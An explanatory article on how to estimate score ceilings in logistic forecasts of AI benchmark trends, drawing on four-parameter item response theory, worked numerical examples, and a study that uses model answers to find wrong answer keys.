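# Estimating the ceiling in logistic models of AI capability trends

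## What a score ceiling is and why trend models need one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for grading the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of questions the system gets right. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* by the research organisation Epoch AI. The pass rate is the average of these ones and zeros, so it cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1.

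On many benchmarks, the highest achievable score is below 1. Some questions have a wrong answer in the key, some have no solution as written, and some graders reject correct work. A capable system that answers honestly loses those points, and the highest score it can still get is the benchmark's ceiling. The loss can be large. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. A forecaster who extends a trend in scores without allowing for the ceiling may predict a date for a score that no system can reach.

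### From a score to a forecast date

Scores plotted against release date tend to follow an S-curve because the questions vary in difficulty. Weak systems fail nearly every question, and a small improvement raises their scores little because even the easiest questions are still too hard. Scores climb fast as systems reach the level of difficulty where most of the questions lie, then slow when only a few hard questions remain.

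Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model this with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. In their model a system's score is σ(α(θ − D)), where θ is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes. A system must gain about 35 points on Epoch AI's capability index to go from 20 to 80 percent on the WeirdML benchmark, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

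The score in that formula depends on time through ability, which has grown roughly linearly for the best systems, by about 0.55 units a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues. If ability grows by g units a year, then α(θ − D) is also linear in time, and the score at date t is σ(k(t − t0)), where k = αg and t0 is the date at which ability equals difficulty.

Scores near the flat ends of the curve give little information about ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model on Epoch AI's index, in which a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier determines a system's ability to within about 0.75 points, and a score of 95 percent only to within about 4 points.

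To estimate when a logistic trend will reach a target score (the crossing date), a forecaster can take the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), of every score. The logit is the inverse of the logistic function, so this turns the trend into a straight line. The forecaster then fits the line and finds the date at which it reaches the logit of the target score. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes the same method for trends of every kind (pick an indicator, estimate its rate of change, solve for the date) and warns that the date means little unless the target is well defined and the observations are comparable.

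In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line from release date to Elo, a rating based on people's choices between two systems' answers, and then a logistic curve from Elo to benchmark score. Because Elo is linear in release date, the forecast score is also a logistic function of time, which gives an S-curve. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they forecast that systems running on the best publicly known agent software would reach a score of 0.9 in December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

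AI systems reached the forecast score earlier than predicted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026. That model had a perfect Cybench score, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in a later Anthropic system card. The later card's model, Claude Mythos Preview, also scored 100 percent on the 35 of 40 challenges that Anthropic could run. A perfect score shows that the ceiling for those challenges is 1, so the forecast was late for some reason other than the ceiling.

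Regulators have begun to rely on dates of this kind. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give time ranges or probability distributions, and must justify their estimates and the assumptions behind them. If a company derives its estimate from a benchmark trend, the ceiling is one of those assumptions.

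### Adding a floor and a ceiling

A plain logistic curve starts at 0 and ends at 1. On questions with four options, though, a system that guesses at random scores about 0.25, and errors in the benchmark can stop the score short of 1. Ho and colleagues point out both departures in a footnote. Stretching the logistic function between two other levels gives the four-parameter logistic curve:

p(t) = c + (d − c)·σ(k(t − t0))

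Here p(t) is the score at date t. The floor c, or lower asymptote, is the score that chance alone produces. The ceiling d, or upper asymptote, is the score that the curve approaches as ability grows without limit, given the benchmark's existing answer key and grader. The midpoint t0 is the date at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling. The slope k determines how fast the score rises, which at the midpoint is k(d − c)/4 a year. A larger k means the score gets from near the floor to near the ceiling in less time. With c = 0 and d = 1, the formula reduces to the plain logistic curve.

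Suppose an invented benchmark of four-option questions has a chance score c = 0.25, a growth rate k = 2 per year and a midpoint t0 at the start of 2026. One year after the midpoint, k(t − t0) is 2 and σ(2) is 0.881. The score is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.881 = 0.911 if the ceiling is 1, and 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.881 = 0.823 if the ceiling is 0.9.

| Date | σ(k(t − t0)) | Score if d = 1 | Score if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
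| Start of 2026 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Start of 2027 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.823 |
| Start of 2028 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.888 |

The gap between the two scores is 0.05 at the midpoint and almost 0.1 two years later. It is even smaller before the midpoint, which is a problem because forecasters usually have to work from early scores.

### Why scores level off

Suppose that a benchmark has 200 questions and the best score has stayed near 0.9 for a year. The ceiling is not necessarily 0.9, because at least four different situations would produce the same flat line, and the ceiling parameter d should not account for all of them.

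Errors in the benchmark can create a true ceiling, which is what the parameter d is meant to represent. If 20 of the 200 questions have a wrong answer key, a system that answers every question correctly will score 0.9 until someone fixes the key.

Slips by the systems can also keep the score below 1. Suppose every answer key is right and the best system knows how to solve every question, but one time in ten it copies a number wrongly or reaches its token limit (one million tokens in a FrontierMath run) before answering. The score is again about 0.9. In educational testing, the four-parameter curve describes the chance that a person answers one question correctly, and its upper limit, d, is called the "slipping parameter". Hladká, Martinková and Brabec (2023), in *New Iterative Algorithms for Estimation of Item Functioning*, interpret 1 − d as the probability that someone with sufficient knowledge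 was inattentive. It is less clear that slips belong in the ceiling for AI trends, where they should lower d only to the extent that they persist however able the systems become. If next year's systems check their work and slip half as often, the score rises to about 0.95, so the plateau at 0.9 was temporary.

A tail of very hard questions can look much like a ceiling below 1. Suppose 180 of a benchmark's 200 questions are ordinary exam problems and 20 demand original research, all with correct answer keys. Scores climb to 0.9, stay there for perhaps two years, and climb again once systems become good enough at research. The ceiling is 1 throughout, but a single logistic curve is the wrong shape for these scores because it climbs only once. The term "ceiling" can also mislead, because *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses its title phrase for the stage at which systems can answer the easy majority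 of questions and differ only on the hard tail. That stage limits how much we can learn from the benchmark, though the attainable score may still be 1.

Progress itself may also slow down. If all 200 questions are valid but a chip shortage holds back new systems for a year, the score stays at 0.9 because ability does not change. The ceiling is 1 in this case too, because d describes how the score depends on ability, and that relation has not changed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to capability and projects that the growth of reasoning ability will pass its inflection point in the near future. The record so far gives little support for treating a slowdown as the default explanation of a flat score. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures, seemingly from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though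 it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A forecaster can seldom tell from the scores alone which of these situations holds. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the ceiling. They use the term stagnation when the top systems are indistinguishable but the ceiling may be far off. They concede that the two are often hard to tell apart because reliable estimates of ceilings are rare, and they use the highest observed score as a proxy for the ceiling.

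Treating a plateau in scores as the ceiling is reasonable for asking whether a benchmark still separates today's systems. In forecasting, however, it would turn every group of hard remaining questions and every pause in progress into a permanent limit. Sampling noise makes this problem worse. The textbook standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1−s)/n), or 0.021 for a score of 0.9 on 200 questions, so a slow rise of two points could easily be mistaken for a plateau. Akhtar and colleagues use a more cautious formula that gives a larger error.

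### Choosing a ceiling and stating the threshold

The simplest approach is to fix the ceiling, d, at 1. Pimpale and colleagues do this for every benchmark but one, and the model of Ho and colleagues also runs from 0 to 100 percent. This leaves one fewer parameter to estimate and is correct for a benchmark without errors. If the answer key has errors, the fitted curve will rise toward scores that AI models can't reach.

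A forecaster can instead fix the ceiling d using information from outside the trend, such as an expert audit of the questions. If the audit finds that a share e of the questions is broken, the ceiling is roughly 1 − e. Where Epoch AI knows a benchmark's error rate, it makes an equivalent adjustment in its capability index by rescaling the scores so that the maximum possible score is 1. The ceiling can also be above 1 when the score is not a share of questions. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, a score of 1 matches the level of human experts. The benchmark's creators estimated the best achievable result on each task, and Pimpale and colleagues used the average of those estimates, 1.67, as their ceiling.

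The remaining option is to estimate the ceiling, d, from the trend together with the other parameters. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted growth curves to the best score to date on several benchmarks. The four-parameter logistic gave a ceiling of 94 percent for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 92 percent for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These ceilings look plausible, but the four-parameter curves were fitted to only seven and eight data points, respectively. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the best fit was a Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve, and its estimated ceiling was 104 percent, above the maximum possible pass rate of 100 percent.

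Whichever treatment a forecaster picks, the crossing date also depends on how the threshold is worded. A raw threshold is a target in the published score, such as 0.85. A rescaled threshold is a target for the rescaled score, (p − c)/(d − c), which measures how far a system has come from floor to ceiling. For a raw threshold T the crossing date is

t* = t0 + (1/k)·logit((T − c)/(d − c))

In the invented benchmark above, a raw threshold of 0.85 is 80 percent of the way from floor to ceiling if the ceiling d is 1, and the trend crosses it in September 2026. If d is 0.9, the same threshold is 92 percent of the way, and the trend crosses it in late March 2027. The trend crosses a raw threshold of 0.9 in December 2026 if d is 1, but never crosses it if d is 0.9, because the curve approaches its ceiling without reaching it.

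By contrast, the trend crosses a rescaled threshold of 0.9 in early February 2027 under either ceiling, although the published score on that day would be 0.925 under one and 0.835 under the other. The dates match only if the slope k and midpoint t0 stay fixed, and refitting the curve with a different ceiling changes both.

Someone who worries about a capability has a rescaled threshold in mind, such as solving nine in ten of the solvable problems. A threshold set as a published score, as in a rule or a wager, is raw. Pimpale and colleagues chose 0.9 on Cybench as an arbitrary marker of strong performance, and with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the raw and rescaled thresholds are the same. If a tenth of the challenges had been broken, reaching a raw score of 0.9 would have required solving all the others.

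## Ceilings for single questions: the slipping parameter in item response theory

Wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording affect particular questions, so a researcher who knows how each AI system answered each question can look for a ceiling on each one. The usual method is item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychometricians developed for school and aptitude tests. An "item" is a single test question. Fitting the models to a table of right and wrong answers produces an ability estimate for each test taker and a curve for each question that shows the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability.

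### Two, three and four parameters

The theory assumes that one unobserved number, the ability θ, determines how well a test taker does. By convention the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer to question i is

P = σ(a_i(θ − b_i))

Ho and colleagues fit this same curve to whole benchmarks, but here it applies to a single question. The difficulty b_i is again the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of success, and the slope a_i is called the discrimination. If b_i = 0 and a_i = 2, a test taker one standard deviation above average succeeds 88 percent of the time, and one who is one standard deviation below average succeeds 12 percent of the time.

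The three-parameter model adds a floor c_i for guessing, and the four-parameter model adds a ceiling as well:

P = c_i + (d_i − c_i)·σ(a_i(θ − b_i))

The four-parameter model has the same form as the trend curve p(t), with ability in place of the date and separate parameters for every question. The slipping parameter d_i is the chance that an arbitrarily able test taker gets question i right. In *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*, Pavlech and Martinková describe how the simpler models nest within this one. Setting d_i = 1 gives the three-parameter model, and setting c_i = 0 as well gives the two-parameter model.

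A small change in d_i can greatly change a strong test taker's estimated ability. For example, a very able student (θ = 3) answering an easy four-option question (b_i = −2, a_i = 2, c_i = 0.25) should miss it about once in 29,000 attempts if d_i = 1, but once in 50 if d_i = 0.98. With d_i = 1, a single careless error is therefore almost proof that the student isn't very able, and the estimate of θ drops sharply, whereas the same error is unremarkable with d_i = 0.98.

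### Why psychometricians neglected the ceiling and came back to it

Barton and Lord introduced the fourth parameter in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (1981). They compared the new model with the three-parameter one on four data sets, using the likelihood, which is the probability that a fitted model assigns to the students' actual answers. The fourth parameter raised the likelihood in only two of the four sets, and it generally left the students' ability estimates unchanged.

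They did not estimate the ceiling, however. According to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021), Barton and Lord fixed it at 0.99 and then at 0.98, rescored thousands of students on four exams, and concluded that the changes were too small to matter in practice. They also used the same value for every question in a test. Estimating the ceiling can never lower the best likelihood, because 1 is one of the possible values. The likelihood's failure to improve in two data sets therefore means that a uniform ceiling of 0.99 or 0.98 was no better than 1 for those tests. A few of the questions could still have had much lower ceilings.

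The model then attracted little work for about 25 years. It was difficult to estimate, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model*, give this as the main reason for the neglect. Linacre (2004), in *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes*, called upper and lower asymptotes "notoriously difficult to estimate" and inferred that Lord had abandoned the model for that reason. Lord's final report to the US Office of Naval Research, *Estimation and Specification Error in Item Response Theory* (1983), doesn't support that inference, because in it he counted the four-parameter model among the project's improvements on the models then in use.

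Interest in the slipping parameter returned in the 2000s in two fields, helped by faster computers. In psychopathology, people with severe symptoms were reluctant to admit to them on questionnaires, so even the most affected respondents did not always endorse a symptom. In computerised adaptive testing, where software picks each question based on earlier answers, one early slip could leave a strong student with a score that was too low. Rulison and Loken found in 2009 that a ceiling slightly below 1 reduced this error. According to Jian and colleagues, Green replied in 2011 that very proficient test takers rarely make such errors on questions of middling difficulty, and that the supposed bias came from selective analysis of the data.

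### Estimating the ceiling of one question

Only answers from test takers well above a question's difficulty provide much information about its ceiling. Linacre recommends estimating the upper asymptote from those answers alone. The estimate may be poor when there are few such test takers, and the Winsteps testing software's manual page *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes* notes that many analysts impute a value instead.

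Newer methods use all the answers but weight them. Meng, Xu and colleagues, in *Marginalized Maximum a Posteriori Estimation for the 4-Parameter Logistic Model*, rewrite the model as a mixture of two states. A test taker can solve question i with probability σ(a_i(θ − b_i)), and then answers correctly with probability d_i. Otherwise, the test taker answers correctly with probability c_i. Adding the two cases gives the four-parameter formula.

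Nobody observes who was capable, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses the current parameter values to compute the probability that each person was capable, given that person's answers. It then updates the parameters as if those probabilities were head counts. The new ceiling is

d_i = (R + s − 1) / (N + s + t − 2)

Here N is the expected number of capable test takers and R is the expected number of those who answered correctly. The prior, which describes what the analyst believes about d_i before seeing the data, is a beta distribution, Beta(s, t), with mean s/(s + t). The steps repeat until the values settle. The method is called "marginalized" because it averages over each person's possible abilities. Estimating every ability jointly with the question parameters can give estimates that stay wrong however many people take the test.

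The prior has a large effect when few test takers are capable. The strongest prior Meng and colleagues tried, Beta(17, 5), amounts to adding 16 correct answers and 4 wrong ones to the data. If 100 people are capable and 95 of them answer correctly, the update gives 111/120, or 0.925, where the data alone would give 0.95. If only five people are capable and all five answer correctly, the update gives 21/25, or 0.84, where the data alone would give 1.

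Culpepper (2015), in *Revisiting the 4-Parameter Item Response Model*, addressed this problem with a fully Bayesian version of the model, which produces a distribution of plausible values for each parameter. It replaces the logistic function with the very similar cumulative normal curve. His simulations supported uniform priors on the floor and ceiling, and he applied the model to 7,491 adolescents' answers to a bullying questionnaire. Loken and Rulison had earlier relied on strong priors to get good estimates. Zhang and colleagues report Culpepper's warning that such priors can cause serious errors if they are centred on the wrong values. They add that the software Loken and Rulison used did not force the ceiling to stay above the floor, and that its estimates sometimes failed to converge with weak priors.

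The choice of prior matters for AI benchmarks. Pavlech and Martinková list Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.8, as one typical prior for d_i, but their own model uses a uniform distribution between c_i and 1. On a benchmark where nearly every answer key is correct, the Beta(8, 2) prior would pull the estimate of d_i toward 0.8 for each question with few capable respondents. Averaging over the benchmark would not remove the error, because those estimates would all be off in the same direction.

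### How many test takers it takes

Meng and colleagues tested their method on simulated exams of 20 questions whose true ceilings they knew. They generated 500 data sets each for 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 test takers. The table shows results for three of the questions in the simulations with 1,000 test takers. The errors are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical distance between the estimated and true ceilings.

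| Question | a_i | b_i | True d_i | b_i + 2/a_i | Error, Beta(17, 5) prior | Error, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | −0.48 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 5.7 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 2.16 | 0.77 | 3.6 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The logistic part of the curve reaches 0.88 at an ability of b_i + 2/a_i, so the curve is close to its ceiling there. Meng and colleagues found that the error in d_i grew with b_i + 2/a_i. In a group of 1,000 people with normally distributed abilities, about 46 lie above 1.7 and probably none above 3.6. The responses therefore leave the ceiling almost undetermined for hard questions with shallow curves.

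Question 5 is only an apparent exception, because the mean of the strong prior, 17/22 or 0.77, happens to be the true value. The strong prior recovers the ceiling to within 0.02, while the flat prior misses it by 0.20. In a real application, nobody would know whether the prior's mean was close to the true ceiling.

More test takers helped, and with 5,000 the choice of prior made a negligible difference for most parameters. A second simulation, in which all questions had average difficulty, recovered ceilings of 0.75 and 0.85 better than ceilings of 0.65 and 0.95. This is discouraging for benchmarks because most of their ceilings should be near 1.

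Meng and colleagues also fitted the models to data from a real reading test with 2,000 students and 50 questions. The model with a free ceiling for each question fitted better than the three-parameter model, and better than models with a common ceiling of 0.98, 0.95 or 0.90. On one question, the success rate of strong students levelled off near 0.85. The three-parameter model gave that question and three others extremely small slopes, because it could only account for strong students' errors by flattening the whole curve. The two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.98, consistent with Barton and Lord's findings. They differed mainly for students more than one standard deviation above average, which is the end of the scale that forecasters care about most.

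Even unlimited data would settle the ceiling only if d_i is identifiable. The analyst has to fix the ability scale and require d_i > c_i, since otherwise different parameter values describe identical curves. Under those conditions, *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (He, 2023) proves that a broad class of models, including the four-parameter one, is asymptotically identifiable. If two sets of curves imply the same probabilities for every pattern of answers, the largest gap between them shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows.

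The theorem assumes a known distribution of ability and exact probabilities for the answer patterns, which no finite group of test takers can supply. The first assumption is awkward for AI because the distribution depends on which models companies chose to release. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of AI agents, shows that estimation can fail in practice even without a ceiling parameter. It added one coefficient to the two-parameter model to test whether newer agents did better on hard tasks than their overall ability implied. Newer agents also had higher overall ability, so a steeper slope for hard tasks could offset a lower coefficient almost perfectly. The likelihood was nearly flat along that trade-off, and the coefficient's sign depended on where the fitting procedure started.

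### From students to AI systems

In 2021, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues introduced the ceiling to AI leaderboards in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, calling it "feasibility". Their model is the four-parameter model with the floor set to 0, so that P = λ_i·σ(γ_i(θ − β_i)), where the feasibility λ_i replaces d_i. They interpret 1 − λ_i as the prevalence of annotation errors that make a question unsolvable, whereas in a school exam 1 − d_i represents carelessness.

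They fitted the model to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, using 161 systems and 11,873 questions. One question with low feasibility asked for two examples of types of Turing machine, but the answer key omitted five types, and the grader accepted only a continuous stretch of text. They also inspected 60 questions by hand, ten from each of six groups. The clearest sign of a bad question was a negative slope, meaning weaker systems answered it correctly more often than stronger ones. The check was small, and three of them agreed only modestly on which questions had flaws, but it showed that people could use patterns in the systems' answers to find errors in an answer key.

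In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale. They collected answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning: GPQA Diamond and versions of the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K. The other four were preference benchmarks, in which a model is given a prompt with two or more responses and must pick the one marked as better in the answer key. Six of the 114 models were reward models, which developers train to score other models' responses.

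They first removed 137 questions on which the most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. That left 19,164. Fitting all the abilities and question parameters together would have meant about 80,000 unknowns, so Land and Bikel split the work into two stages:

1. They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 questions that stronger models tended to get right more often. In this stage they fixed the ceiling at 1 and the floor at the chance level, and used one slope for each of 32 subsets of the benchmarks.
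2. They held those abilities fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 questions separately, with b_i between −2 and 2, a_i between 1/15 and 15, and c_i and d_i anywhere from 0 to 1.

The panel has only 114 models, compared with thousands of students in the simulations, but the curves are far steeper. The first-stage slopes ran from 3.6 to 15, compared with 0.49 to 1.35 for the simulated exam. On a question with a slope of 8 and average difficulty, a model is near the ceiling once its ability exceeds 0.25. If abilities were normally distributed, about 46 of the 114 models would be near the ceiling. For a question with b_i = 1.5, only about five would be, which is too few to distinguish a ceiling of 0.9 from one of 1.

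The fitted ceilings fell mostly at the extremes. For 12,357 questions, or 64 percent, d_i was above 0.999, and for 151 it was below 0.001. We would expect this if most answer keys are right, a few are wrong, and strong models seldom slip on questions they can solve. But d_i was a poor guide to which questions people should review first, because thousands of questions had nearly the same value.

The free fits could also get stuck in local minima, where no small change to the parameters improves the fit although a better solution exists elsewhere. One question in the benchmark RewardBench 2 had a wrong answer key, and strong models consistently rejected the keyed answer. The free fit still gave the question a ceiling of 0.73. When Land and Bikel restarted the fit from a falling curve, they found the better solution, with a ceiling near 0.

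To remedy this, they fitted every question twice, first with d_i fixed at 1 and then with d_i fixed at 0, leaving the other three parameters free each time. They then subtracted the first fit's average log-likelihood per model from the second's. A positive difference means that a curve that falls to 0 as ability grows fits the answers better.

### One question worked by hand

Suppose ten invented models, ordered from weakest to strongest, answer two questions. A 1 marks an answer that matches the key.

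| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the ten models match the key on each question, so the two questions have the same total score, but their patterns of matches are opposite.

On question A, the four successes are all among the weaker models, but the curve can only rise with ability. With a ceiling of 1, the best-fitting curve is therefore flat at 0.4 across all ten models and rises to 1 only beyond the strongest. Its log-likelihood is 4 ln 0.4 + 6 ln 0.6 = −6.73, or −0.673 per model.

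With a ceiling of 0, the curve can start at a floor of 2/3 for the first six models and fall steeply to 0 before the seventh. "Floor" here means the level for weak models, even though it is above the ceiling. The last four misses then have probability 1 and don't lower the log-likelihood, which is 4 ln(2/3) + 2 ln(1/3) = −3.82, or −0.382 per model. The difference is 0.29 per model in favour of d_i = 0, so the observed answers are about 18 times as probable under the falling curve.

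For question B, by contrast, a ceiling of 1 fits better than a ceiling of 0. With a ceiling of 0, the best fit is the flat curve, which has a log-likelihood of −0.673 per model. With a ceiling of 1, the curve can stay at 0.25 for the first eight models and rise to 1 before the ninth. That gives 2 ln 0.25 + 6 ln 0.75 = −4.50, or −0.450 per model. The difference is −0.22, which suggests that question B is hard but sound.

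Question A also shows how a free fit can get stuck. On the flat curve, the rise lies beyond the strongest model, so moving the ceiling d_i from 1 to 0.7 or 0.5 leaves the likelihood unchanged. A procedure that improves the fit by small steps therefore leaves d_i at its current value, which becomes the estimate.

### How well the comparison finds bad keys

To check their ranking, Land and Bikel had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge each answer key after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Among the 200 questions with the largest differences, GPT-5.4 judged 95 percent of the keys wrong, excluding questions it considered a matter of taste. Ranking the questions by the lowest d_i from the free fit gave 87 percent. Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5 percent, so most of the signal comes from disagreement among strong models, and the forced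 comparison adds a modest improvement.

The comparison needs a reasonably large panel of models. For the 100 highest-ranked questions, precision was 98 percent with all 114 models, 97 percent with 57, 90 percent with 29 and 71 percent with seven.

These percentages depend on the judge. GPT-5.4 may share the errors of the other strong models and so confirm their mistaken objections to a correct key. Removing it from the panel of 114 barely changed the ranking, but that does not rule out errors common to the whole panel. Many of the models also have overlapping training data, so the panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

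### Wrong, ambiguous or too hard

A low d_i means that the strongest models' answers in the panel don't match the answer key. At least three kinds of question would produce that result.

The answer key may be wrong. Land and Bikel traced many such errors to mechanical rules for building a benchmark, such as marking a response as better because it satisfies a formatting constraint. They traced others to older datasets, whose errors later benchmarks had copied.

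A question may also have no single best answer. If two options are equally defensible, capable models may split between them, and the ceiling will be around 0.5. If they all choose the option that the answer key marks wrong, the ceiling will be near 0.

Finally, the key may be right and the question too hard for every model so far. Six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions had a positive difference. Land and Bikel treated all GPQA keys as correct, because non-experts cannot reliably judge them. On these six, as on question A, weak models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. One of the six asks which pitfalls most often cause hidden errors in genomics. The keyed answer lists two, and the leading alternative adds a third. A reader could reasonably suspect that the question is ambiguous.

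Land and Bikel conclude that the answers alone cannot separate these cases, and that a large difference should flag a question for review. When they removed the upper bound of 2 on the difficulty b_i, precision among the top 200 fell by about 5 percentage points. One likely reason is that the fit could then treat a question with a wrong key as extremely hard, with a ceiling of 1 that no existing model had approached. Keeping the bound, however, may give a low ceiling to a valid question far beyond today's models. Expert review can settle whether a question is valid, and so can stronger models if they start to give the keyed answer.

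### From question ceilings to a benchmark ceiling

The expected benchmark score at ability θ is the average of the curves P_i(θ). As θ grows without limit, σ(a_i(θ − b_i)) approaches 1 for every question with a positive slope, and P_i approaches d_i. The benchmark's ceiling is therefore the average of its questions' ceilings:

d = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n

In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions, 180 have a correct answer key, and even the best systems slip on these once in a hundred times, so d_i = 0.99. Another 12 have a wrong key and d_i = 0. The last 8 have two defensible answers and d_i = 0.5. The ceiling is (178.2 + 0 + 4)/200, or 0.911. The simpler formula 1 − e, with all 20 flawed questions counted as errors, gives 0.90. The two results are close because ignoring slips raises the simpler estimate, while counting every ambiguous question as wrong lowers it.

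Land and Bikel's results suggest that ceilings differ widely even within one family of tests. Their comparison favoured d_i = 0 for 112 of 349 fitted questions in the hard chat subset of RM-Bench, a preference benchmark, but for only 2 of 1,283 in the hardest level of MATH. If models always failed those questions and a sufficiently capable model always answered the others correctly, the ceilings would be 0.68 for the RM-Bench subset and 0.998 for the MATH level.

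Counting flagged questions still does not reliably measure the error rate. Across all the benchmarks, 874 questions had a positive difference. GPT-5.4 classified 81 percent of these flagged questions, about 710, as having a wrong key or no objectively better answer. It classified only 3 percent of the unflagged questions the same way, but there were some 18,300 of those, so they would contribute roughly 550 more. On these figures, the method misses about four in ten flawed questions. A ceiling computed from the flags alone could therefore be too high, or it could be too low if many flagged questions are merely hard.

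Averaging the fitted d_i directly has similar problems. Random errors largely cancel across thousands of estimates, but errors in the same direction remain. Hard questions that today's models miss would pull the average down, and free fits stuck at values such as 0.73 when the true ceiling is 0 would push it up.

A system can also score above the ceiling if it has learned the benchmark's mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that ranks high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with 78 percent of the wrong keys that Land and Bikel detected on preference tasks, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Its training data may have included the benchmark questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because Skywork has not released the data. On a benchmark where a tenth of the keys are wrong, a system that always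 chose the truly better response would score 0.9, while one that got every valid question right and matched 78 percent of the wrong keys would score 0.978.

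## What trend data can and cannot say about the ceiling

Most forecasters have only a total score and release date for each system, often for no more than ten record-setting systems, rather than a hundred models' answers to every question. These data reveal more about the ceiling d as scores get closer to it. Early scores fit almost any ceiling. Scores on a plateau are far more informative, but a plateau shows where today's systems have stopped improving, which can be well below the ceiling.

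### Why early scores fit almost any ceiling

With a floor of 0, the four-parameter curve is p = d·σ(k(t − t0)). Long before the midpoint, k(t − t0) is a large negative number, and σ(x) is then almost equal to e^x. The score is therefore approximately

p ≈ d·e^(−k·t0)·e^(kt)

This is exponential growth. A forecaster can estimate the growth rate k and the product d·e^(−k·t0) from it, but not d and t0 separately. Doubling the ceiling d and moving the midpoint t0 later by (ln 2)/k leaves the product unchanged, so the predicted early scores stay the same. If k is 2 per year, that delay is about four months.

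The curve is not exactly exponential, so early scores do contain a trace of the ceiling. Taking the reciprocal of the full formula shows how faint it is:

1/p = 1/d + e^(−kt)/A

In a logistic model, 1/p = 1/d + 1/u, where p is the score, d is the ceiling and u = A·e^(kt) is the pure exponential. At a score of 0.02, 1/p is 50, and the ceiling contributes 1 to that total if d = 1 and 1.11 if d = 0.9, a difference that no evaluation could detect. Expanding for small u gives p ≈ u − u²/d. The ceiling first appears in the second term, which is about p²/d, so lowering d from 1 to 0.9 reduces the score by about p²/9. At p = 0.3 that is 1 percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of 2.6 points on 300 questions.

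Even this comparison overstates the difference between curves with different ceilings, because it holds k and A fixed. A real fit adjusts them too, which removes most of the remaining difference. The three curves below all pass through a score of 0.05 in year 0 and 0.30 in year 2.

| Ceiling d | Slope k | Midpoint t0 | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
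| 1 | 1.05 | 2.8 | 0.050 | 0.131 | 0.300 | 0.550 | 0.777 | 0.966 |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 2.5 | 0.050 | 0.133 | 0.300 | 0.514 | 0.675 | 0.784 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 0.050 | 0.139 | 0.300 | 0.461 | 0.550 | 0.595 |

In year 1 the curves differ by less than 1 point, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points on 300 questions. By year 4 they are 23 points apart. A forecaster whose data end in year 2 has almost no basis for choosing among them. Statisticians call a parameter like d weakly identifiable in this situation, because the data could in principle determine it but very different values fit almost equally well.

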